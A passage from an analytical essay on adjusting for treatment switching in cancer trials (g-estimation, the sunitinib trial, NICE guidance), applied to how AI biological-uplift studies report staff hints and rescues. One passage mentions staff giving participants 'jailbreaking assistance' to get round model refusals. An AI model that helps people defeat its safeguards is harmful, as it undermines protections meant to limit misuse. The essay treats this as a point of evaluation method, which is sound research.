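where T(off) is the time a patient spent off the drug, T(on) is the time spent on it, and U is how long the patient would have survived without it. The unknown is ψ. The term exp(ψ) converts time on the drug into the equivalent time without it. If it is 0.5, the drug doubles survival time, so a patient who lived 10 weeks off the drug and 40 weeks on it would have lived 10 + 20 = 30 weeks without it.

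Analysts find ψ by trying many values, a procedure called g-estimation. Suppose patients in the drug arm survive an average of 60 weeks, all on the drug, and control patients survive an average of 50 weeks, 20 off the drug and then 30 on it.

| Value tried for exp(ψ) | Drug arm without the drug | Control arm without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 60 weeks | 50 weeks |
| 2/3 | 40 weeks | 40 weeks |
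| 1/2 | 30 weeks | 35 weeks |

The arms match at a factor of two thirds, so the drug extends survival from 40 weeks to 60. That is a gain of 20 weeks, whereas comparing the arms directly gives a gain of only 10. Real analyses usually compare the arms' whole survival patterns with a log-rank test, not their averages. "Rank-preserving" means that the drug changes how long patients live but not the order in which they would die.

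The main assumption is a common treatment effect, meaning that a week on the drug helps patients who switch late as much as those who had it from the start. This is often doubtful in cancer, because switchers usually have more advanced disease. If they benefit less, the model subtracts too much from their survival times, so it underestimates how long they would have lived without the drug and overestimates the drug's benefit. In Latimer and colleagues' first simulations, the bias often exceeded 10% of the treatment effect when switchers benefited about 25% less. Analysts can test how much this matters by rerunning the model with a smaller effect for switchers, such as 70% of the full effect, but they have to choose the percentage themselves.

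The standard model estimates only one drug effect, so it doesn't suit trials in which patients switch to several different drugs. Attempts to estimate several effects at once have not been reliable. The model also works less well when the control treatment prolongs life, because it counts time off the new drug as untreated.

Among patients still alive when the trial ends, the model shortens the follow-up of switchers but not of other patients, so the length of follow-up becomes related to how ill patients were. Analysts can correct this by cutting follow-up short for everyone in the affected arm, which is called recensoring. However, this loses late deaths, which may be the most informative ones for long-term survival. Gorrod and colleagues recommend giving results with and without recensoring, since simulations have often found that the two are biased in opposite directions.

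### The sunitinib trial

Sunitinib is a cancer drug for gastrointestinal stromal tumours, which grow in the wall of the digestive tract. *Complete Longitudinal Analyses of the Randomized, Placebo-controlled, Phase III Trial of Sunitinib* (Demetri, Garrett and colleagues, 2012) reports on patients for whom an earlier drug, imatinib, had failed. The researchers assigned 243 patients to sunitinib and 118 to placebo. Patients on placebo could switch to sunitinib if their disease progressed, and all of them could switch after an interim analysis in January 2005 showed that sunitinib slowed the disease. By the end, 103 of the 118 (87%) had switched.

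| Analysis | Median survival, sunitinib | Median survival, placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As randomised | 72.7 weeks | 64.9 weeks | 0.876 (0.679 to 1.129) | 0.306 |
| Adjusted for switching | 72.7 weeks | 39.0 weeks | 0.505 (0.262 to 1.134) | 0.306 |

A hazard ratio compares the death rates in the two arms, and a ratio below 1 favours sunitinib. Adjustment increased the reduction in the death rate from about 12% to about 50%, entirely by lowering the estimated survival in the placebo arm.

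The P value is the same in both rows because Demetri and colleagues kept the one from the ordinary analysis. If sunitinib had no effect, exp(ψ) would be 1 and nobody's survival time would need adjusting, so the unadjusted comparison already tests for no effect. Consistent with this, the upper limit of the confidence interval hardly moved, from 1.129 to 1.134, while the lower limit fell from 0.679 to 0.262. After adjustment, a very large benefit was plausible, but the evidence that sunitinib prolonged life at all was no stronger.

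Demetri and colleagues consider the adjusted result credible partly because it matches the interim analysis, which gave a hazard ratio of 0.49 (0.29 to 0.83) for survival. The match is somewhat reassuring, but the two analyses share many patients, and interim results that lead researchers to end a comparison early are often too favourable.

The assumption of a common treatment effect is also open to some doubt. Patients who started on sunitinib had a median of 26.6 weeks before their disease progressed, while those who switched to it had only 10.4 weeks after switching. But tumours shrank in a similar share of both groups (7% and 10%), and time to progression isn't the same as survival. If switchers did gain less from each week on the drug, the estimate of 0.505 overstates sunitinib's benefit.

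In NICE's appraisal of sunitinib, adjusting for switching lowered the estimated cost of each additional year of life in full health from about £77,000 to about £27,000.

### What the NICE documents ask analysts to justify

Technical Support Document 24 extends document 16, and analysts are meant to use them together. Neither is formal NICE guidance. Analysts first have to justify adjusting at all. They should adjust only for switches that would not happen in ordinary care, such as switches to a drug that the health service doesn't offer at that stage. If patients would normally get the second drug, the result should include its effect.

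Analysts should always give the intention-to-treat result too. They should say who could switch, how many did, when they did so and which treatments they received, and should state whether they chose the adjustment method in advance. Gorrod and colleagues then set out requirements for each method:

| Method | What analysts should justify | What they should show |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | That the records include the characteristics influencing both switching and survival | How they handled missing data, the spread of the weights, and results with and without any cap |
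| Structural failure time model | That switchers would benefit as much as patients who had the drug from the start | The search for ψ, results with and without recensoring, and results with a different effect for switchers |
| Two-stage estimation | That patients are comparable at a set point, usually when disease progresses, given their recorded characteristics | How long after that point they switched, and results from different models |

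Two-stage estimation is a compromise between the other two methods. Analysts first compare switchers with non-switchers in the same arm from the point of disease progression, adjusting for their condition at that time. They then use the estimated effect of switching to shorten the switchers' survival times. The estimated benefit can therefore be smaller for switchers than for patients who started on the drug. But the simple version assumes that nothing important changes between progression and the switch, so a long delay is a problem. It often did best in Latimer and colleagues' simulations, but these favored it because switching happened soon after progression.

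Analysts should generally try several methods, because each relies on different assumptions. For the kidney cancer drug pazopanib, inverse probability weighting gave a cost of about £49,000 per year of life in full health, while a structural failure time model gave about £33,000. The NICE Decision Support Unit found no evidence in the published documents that anyone had fully weighed the methods' assumptions against each other.

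Sometimes it is best not to adjust. The NICE Decision Support Unit advises that intention-to-treat analysis may be the least biased option when few patients switch, when the drug has a small effect, or when switchers gain much less from it than patients originally assigned to it. In these cases, adjustment removes little bias and adds errors of its own.

Reporting of these adjustments has been poor. Gorrod and colleagues reviewed 40 cancer appraisals published between January 2020 and April 2022. In seven, companies had adjusted the main trial's results for treatment switching, but only one of the seven discussed the key assumptions in the main submission. None explained how the patient characteristics for weighting or two-stage estimation were chosen, and at least five put important details in appendices that NICE doesn't publish. An earlier review, *Adjusting for treatment switching in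 oncology trials*, suggests that poor reporting may partly explain why these methods are not more widely accepted. In the appraisals covered by *How Has Treatment Switching Been Accounted for*, the structural failure time model was the most common choice, and NICE generally found that adjustment left uncertainty but gave some confidence that a benefit existed.

Only the appraisal of pembrolizumab for bowel cancer discussed its assumptions, and its justification still fell short. In the control arm, 56 patients (36%) switched to pembrolizumab and another 35 to similar drugs. The company preferred two-stage estimation. It rejected weighting because the trial had not recorded all the relevant characteristics, and the structural failure time model because the common treatment effect seemed unlikely. Gorrod and colleagues object that two-stage estimation also needs good records at the time of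 progression, and that some patients appeared to have switched too long after progression. The company also seems not to have adjusted for switches to similar drugs in the pembrolizumab arm, which could have biased the result in pembrolizumab's favour.

### How the assumptions fit uplift studies

No public uplift study appears to have used multiple imputation, inverse probability weighting or a structural failure time model to estimate what participants would have achieved without staff help. The closest example is Active Site's exploratory analysis of how long participants took to succeed, which used simple censoring when participants left the study or deviated from the protocol.

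Most of these methods would be hard to use in uplift studies. At Los Alamos, all six participants who failed their first attempt apparently received guidance. That leaves nobody who got stuck and had no guidance, and weighting requires such people to represent those who were guided. Imputation would mean predicting six people's second attempts from four people who never needed one. The NICE Decision Support Unit stresses that the relevant figure is the share of *eligible* patients who switch. Only 60% of the Los Alamos volunteers needed a guided restart, but they were all of the volunteers who were eligible for one.

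Rare success is a problem even in a larger study. Four people in Active Site's AI arm completed all three core tasks. If one of them had a weight of five and the others a weight of one, the arm would have eight weighted successes, and that one person would double the estimated success rate. These methods have many more events to use in a cancer trial where most patients die during follow-up.

The structural failure time model suits laboratory tasks poorly for a more basic reason. It represents a treatment's effect as a change in the time until an event that every patient will eventually experience. Many novices would never complete a difficult task, however long they had, so a change in speed can't describe the effect of a hint that lets them succeed. The standard model also assumes that patients who switch receive the treatment under test. This is true of a control participant who secretly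 uses a chatbot, but not of one who gets a hint from an expert.

Hints also differ far more than doses of a drug do. A hint may remind a participant to read a label or reveal that the whole plan is wrong. Gorrod et al. (2025), in *Adjusting for switches to multiple treatments*, note that earlier work has mostly dealt with switches between a trial's own treatments, and they test methods for cases where participants may switch to one of several treatments. They suggest that analysts take expert advice and group treatments with similar effects, but they say the best way to handle several kinds of switch still needs research. Their methods also deal with defined treatments, whereas an expert may make up a hint on the spot.

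Weighting also depends on knowing why participants were helped. Unlike a doctor following a blood sugar limit, an expert in a laboratory may step in because a participant looks lost, has already asked twice or is about to waste the last of the materials. These signs probably predict failure better than anything in the participant's file, but neither laboratory trial published a log of them. Without that record, weighting would leave much of the original bias in place.

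Non-responder imputation needs much less data, only a list of who was rescued. For a yes-or-no outcome, carrying the last value forward gives the same result, because a participant who needs a rescue has not yet finished. Even non-responder imputation is only partly possible for the Los Alamos study, because nobody published which participants received hints.

Analysts can also use results from another study. In a trial of lenalidomide for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, about half of the control patients switched to the drug. The company estimated how long the control patients would have lived without it by using older trials that had enrolled patients between 1980 and 1997 and adjusting for differences in patients' characteristics. This roughly halved the control arm's estimated survival. NICE's committee thought the resulting survival benefit was out of proportion to the drug's effect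 on disease progression, and the independent assessors noted evidence that survival had improved since the older trials. Uplift researchers have even fewer results to use. Active Site's control arm is one of the few published groups of novices who worked in a laboratory without technical instruction, but they did separate tasks over eight weeks, so their results are a poor guide to how the Los Alamos volunteers would have done alone in three days.

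## What uplift reports disclose and what guidance asks for

Readers can account for staff help only when a report mentions it, and many teams publish little about their uplift studies. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers didn't expect to publish the other three because of proprietary or security concerns. Guidance on these studies is recent, and the three documents that deal with them most directly have no rule on what staff should do when a participant gets stuck. Following some of their recommendations would still lead teams to disclose help, and reporting standards for medical trials come closer to covering it directly.

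### Planning studies and system cards

In biological misuse studies without lab work, participants usually write plans or answer questions. RAND and OpenAI each published a study of this kind in 2024. Anthropic reports its own in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

| Study | Who took part | Effect of adding AI to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack planning (2024) | 36 people, from novices to specialists | No significant difference in the quality of the plans |
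| OpenAI, biological threat tasks (2024) | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 system card (2025) | PhD-level experts | 1.97 times the internet-only result on a virology task |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026) | 33 participants in a trial with PhD-level biologists | 0.64 of the available marks, against 0.37 with the internet only |

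Staff have less reason to rescue participants in a planning study, because nobody runs out of usable material. They can still explain what a plan has to cover, comment on a draft or help with the model. RAND's participants used models with their ordinary safeguards and ran into refusals, while OpenAI gave its participants a less restricted research version. Staff could help a participant who is stuck on a refusal by showing them how to get round it.

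McCaslin and colleagues mention that possibility in the appendix on human uplift studies in STREAM, their reporting standard. They suggest that, to measure the most a model can do, researchers may have to give participants either a model without safeguards or "jailbreaking assistance", meaning help with wording requests so that the model answers despite its safeguards. Only the AI arm can receive this help. The appendix recommends reporting whether the safeguards were on, but doesn't recommend reporting how much help participants had in defeating them.

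System cards leave more basic questions unanswered. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed found it "very difficult to know what was actually done" from these documents, including whether participants had a day or a week. A system card that omits how long a study lasted is unlikely to report how often staff stepped in. If a card doesn't mention help, staff may have given none or may not have thought it worth recording.

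These omissions can affect important decisions. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as a report that leaves out key methodological details for safety reasons. The card includes a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring biological weapons. Zhang reports that notable uplift in Anthropic's acquisition trials contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. If staff helped participants in that trial, the measured uplift could have been too high or too low, and outsiders could not tell.

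Reports are also thin for reasons other than security. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write them on tight commercial schedules, often with several internal teams and outside evaluators contributing at once. Government reports can be brief too. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 trends report, for example, summarises results from many tests, including work on laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, so it has little room to describe how staff ran each one.

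### Limits on help without a stated rule

Zhang gives much more detail about a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Of its 57 participants, ten had no science background and alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and programming experience, and each worked in only one condition. The headline figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since the paper gives an odds-ratio interval for it. Accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%.

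The paper gives no rule on what staff could tell a participant who was stuck, but the study's design limited what they could give away. The researchers who collected the data had no access to the answers, except for two benchmarks that were already public, and they didn't see the results until data collection had finished. They could still have explained a confusing question or suggested a better prompt, and the paper doesn't mention whether they did.

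Every 30 minutes, participants also submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it. If they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, they could stop and hand in what they had, so staff did not need to rescue anyone to get a result. The half-hourly answers would also make any help easier to analyse, because someone with a timed log of hints could look up each participant's last answer before a hint.

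After each task, the researchers asked participants in both conditions whether they had ever felt stuck and what they had done about it. The researchers analysed 28 features of the written responses, including confusion, frustration and independent research, but not help from another person. The published results therefore don't show whether any participants said they had asked someone for help.

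This matters more than usual because most participants in the written tasks were themselves "in-person staff", paid by the hour. Zhang argues that they had little reason to cheat because they earned nothing extra for good answers. That is a fair point about deliberate cheating, but colleagues also help each other out of friendliness. McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants from the same organisation may help each other in ways that conflict with a study's aims.

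For one of the eight sets of problems, a long virology task, the researchers gave all participants the published paper that described the underlying method. The control group averaged 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, making this the only set on which AI users did not do better. Zhang suspects that AI had less to contribute because participants had to read the right source but no longer had to find it.

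The paper was part of the task, so it doesn't count as staff help, but it served as a hint to both groups. The result fits the expectation that equal help narrows the gap between groups, but it is weak evidence because only about 15 people attempted the task and nobody tested a version without the paper. The researchers also disclose that they mistakenly left a required section out of the instructions and had to score the last part on seven criteria instead of ten.

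### Where the guidance comes close

STREAM, published in August 2025, is mainly a standard for reporting benchmark results, with 28 criteria. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Paskov and colleagues report their interviewees' problems and suggested solutions without endorsing any one approach. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is the most extensive of the three, with 33 guidelines for researchers planning studies and reviewers judging them.

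None of the 33 guidelines mentions hints, rescues or what to do when a participant gets stuck. This may be because Paskov and colleagues asked the researchers they interviewed to concentrate on difficulties specific to AI. Helping people who get stuck is a difficulty in any hands-on test, so a researcher who had struggled with it might well have left it out.

The published list of themes from those interviews mentions "expert human hotlines" as a possible control condition. If participants in that condition can call an expert whenever they like, the study compares AI with expert advice. If an expert who happens to be in the room steps in now and then, the result is harder to interpret, because readers don't know how much of it to attribute to the expert.

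McCaslin and colleagues caution that training only the AI arm to use AI may also teach those participants some biology and inflate the difference between arms, so they suggest training both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping conditions identical except for AI access, and warns against combining AI with extra training. An expert who helps AI users write prompts, as at Los Alamos, is in effect training them one at a time, so the same objection applies.

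Several of the guidelines would also help readers judge whether staff could have favoured one arm. Researchers should report whether the people running the study knew who had AI, state openly when blinding was impossible, and describe the setting, including the level of supervision. A table of threats to validity gives the example of a researcher enthusiastic about AI who gives the AI group a richer introduction to the study or judges its work more favourably. Such a researcher could also give that group better hints, though the example doesn't mention hints.

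The guideline on managing participants comes closest to requiring a log of rescues and hints, because it says to "document all communications". Taken literally, this includes hints spoken in the laboratory. But the surrounding advice is to name a contact person, reply within a set time such as 24 to 48 hours, and prepare standard answers to common questions, which suggests that the instruction was meant for emails. Another guideline calls for a timestamped log of decisions about data quality. That log would include a decision to discard a participant's results, but probably not a guided restart.

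Compliance checks miss almost all of the hints and other help that participants receive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes intention-to-treat the main analysis and the complier effect a secondary check. Its example of compliance is using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. A participant who did that and also received ten hints from an expert would count as fully compliant, and neither analysis would reveal the hints.

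Some researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed favour an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This might uncover some forbidden help, if participants realised it was against the rules, but the proposed amnesty doesn't cover the staff who gave it. The interviewees would also use the admissions to exclude data, which can bias the comparison.

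### Reporting both versions

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report both the original and the revised analysis if they have to change the main outcome or how they measure success during a study. By this standard, Active Site's team should have reported virus results under both the original pass mark and the lower one they adopted after the study.

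For staff help, the recommendation is a little like the usability testers' practice of giving completion rates with and without assists. If a team planned to count every finish as a success and later decided to count rescued finishes as failures, it would report both rates. But the recommendation applies only when researchers change their plan. A team that planned from the start to count rescued finishes as successes could follow it without ever publishing the rate that counts them as failures.

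A model sentence for stating results may do more to expose help. Researchers fill in blanks for the population, the AI condition, the size of the effect, the human outcome, the comparison condition and the study period. For the Los Alamos pilot, an accurate version would compare participants who had ChatGPT, the internet and an expert on call with participants who had the internet and an expert on call. However, the model sentence has no separate blank for help, so someone who hadn't thought about the expert could easily leave the expert out and misdescribe both conditions without noticing.

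The guidelines draw on well-tested methods from medicine, psychology and economics, but nobody has yet shown that following them as a set improves uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges this and calls for expert review and pilot testing before anyone relies on the AI-specific parts. Such a pilot could sensibly look for help given to stuck participants, because it tends to come up once a study is under way.

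### What medical reporting standards add

McCaslin and colleagues refer uplift researchers to two medical standards updated in 2025, SPIRIT for trial protocols and CONSORT for trial reports. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the checklists from SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, which in 2020 extended earlier editions of those standards to trials of medical AI. STREAM's appendix also lists the 1998 statistical guideline ICH E9, but not the later addendum that explains how to account for rescue.

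The most useful idea in the medical standards is concomitant care, meaning any other treatment that patients receive alongside the one they were assigned. Painkillers, physiotherapy and rescue drugs can be concomitant care, and staff help is the obvious equivalent in an uplift study. Under SPIRIT 2025, researchers should state in the protocol which concomitant care they will permit or prohibit, and under CONSORT 2025 they should report what concomitant care each group received during the trial.

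A report of concomitant care for each arm would cover the help permitted at Los Alamos, which a list of protocol deviations would omit, as well as any forbidden hints at Active Site.

CONSORT 2025 also asks authors to describe how staff actually delivered the treatment and the comparison, including who delivered them and whether they followed the plan. In an uplift study, this description should include any expert coaching of the AI arm. Authors must also report important changes made after the trial began, with reasons. That item would cover a gate that researchers loosened on day 2, but not a rescue that the protocol already allowed.

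| Recommendation | What it would show about help | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT 2025: concomitant care permitted or prohibited | The rule that staff were meant to follow | Whether they followed it |
| CONSORT 2025: concomitant care in each group | Help that each arm received, permitted or not | The stage and time of each act |
| CONSORT 2025: treatments as delivered | Coaching that became part of the AI condition | Minor hints that nobody considered part of the treatment |
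| CONSORT 2025: changes after the start | New or looser gates, and changes to the rules on help | Help under the original rules |
| The 33 guidelines: blinding of administrators | Whether helpers knew who had AI | Whether they helped anyone |
| The 33 guidelines: level of supervision | Whether staff were present to help | What they did while present |
| The 33 guidelines: document all communications | Potentially every hint, if the team publishes the record | Everything, if the team keeps the record private |
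| STREAM appendix: notable breaches and contamination | Serious cases of forbidden help | Permitted help, and breaches that the team thought minor |

The item on concomitant care in each group is the most useful of these to a reader, but a report can meet it while saying very little. The sentence "technical assistance was available in both arms" arguably meets it, and would be true whether staff helped two people or everybody. Medical readers can often guess what ordinary care involves, because hospitals have routines and doctors keep prescription records. Uplift studies have no ordinary level of help for readers to assume, so reporting the amount of help given is more important than in most drug trials.

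Readers learn the most from having both the protocol and the report. For example, a protocol might allow experts to answer questions about equipment, and the report might list 40 such answers in the control arm and 12 in the AI arm. Readers can then see that staff may have followed the rule and still given the arms very different amounts of help. With only the protocol, they might assume that both arms received the same amount.

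### Disclosure and security

Public reports should leave out some details of a dangerous task, because a list of the obstacles that stopped novices and the advice that got them past those obstacles could help someone carry out the task. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers omit sensitive details from the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which approved readers see more than the public does, and boards of scientific and security experts to advise on what is hazardous.

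These concerns clearly apply to the content of a hint and may apply to the exact problem that prompted it, but they don't apply to the number of hints in each arm. Knowing that staff gave 14 hints to the control arm and 9 to the AI arm wouldn't help a reader complete the task, but it would make the result much easier to interpret.

Counts of how many people had help at each stage need more thought, because they show where novices have trouble, and an attacker might use them to decide where to seek expert help. But both laboratory trials published success rates by stage, which already reveal much the same information. Adding the counts would reveal little more, especially if the report identifies stages by number. When even the number of stages is sensitive, researchers could still publish totals for each arm and leave the rest to an independent reviewer.

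Zhang shows that a team can describe its procedures while protecting dangerous content. The paper leaves out operational instructions and gives mostly combined results, but it does not withhold the findings altogether, on the grounds that doing so would make it harder for governments to respond. It still includes the time limits, the stopping rule and the questions participants answered after each task. It could also have reported how many times staff helped participants without adding any biological detail.

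Privacy is a more plausible objection in very small studies. If an arm consists of five colleagues, a report that one of them needed three rescues on the second day may identify that person to coworkers. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by reporting totals for each arm. The objection is weaker for the Los Alamos pilot, whose published results already show how each of the ten participants did on each day.

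Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with, because a company can withhold a whole study without giving a security reason. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed said contracts can guarantee evaluators the right to publish. The paper adds that this depends on bargaining power, which evaluators may lack if they rely on the developer for access to the model. A tally of hints seems unlikely to contain trade secrets, but a developer might not want to publish one that made a reassuring result look doubtful.

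Independent review could reassure readers when a report leaves things out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out levels of transparency, and at the third, an outside party confirms that researchers did what they reported. For staff help, a reviewer could compare the published totals with a confidential log to check that researchers had not left out awkward cases. If staff kept no log, the reviewer would have to rely on the staff's memories. Romero-Severson and colleagues would also have to rely on memory if someone now asked how many hints they gave.
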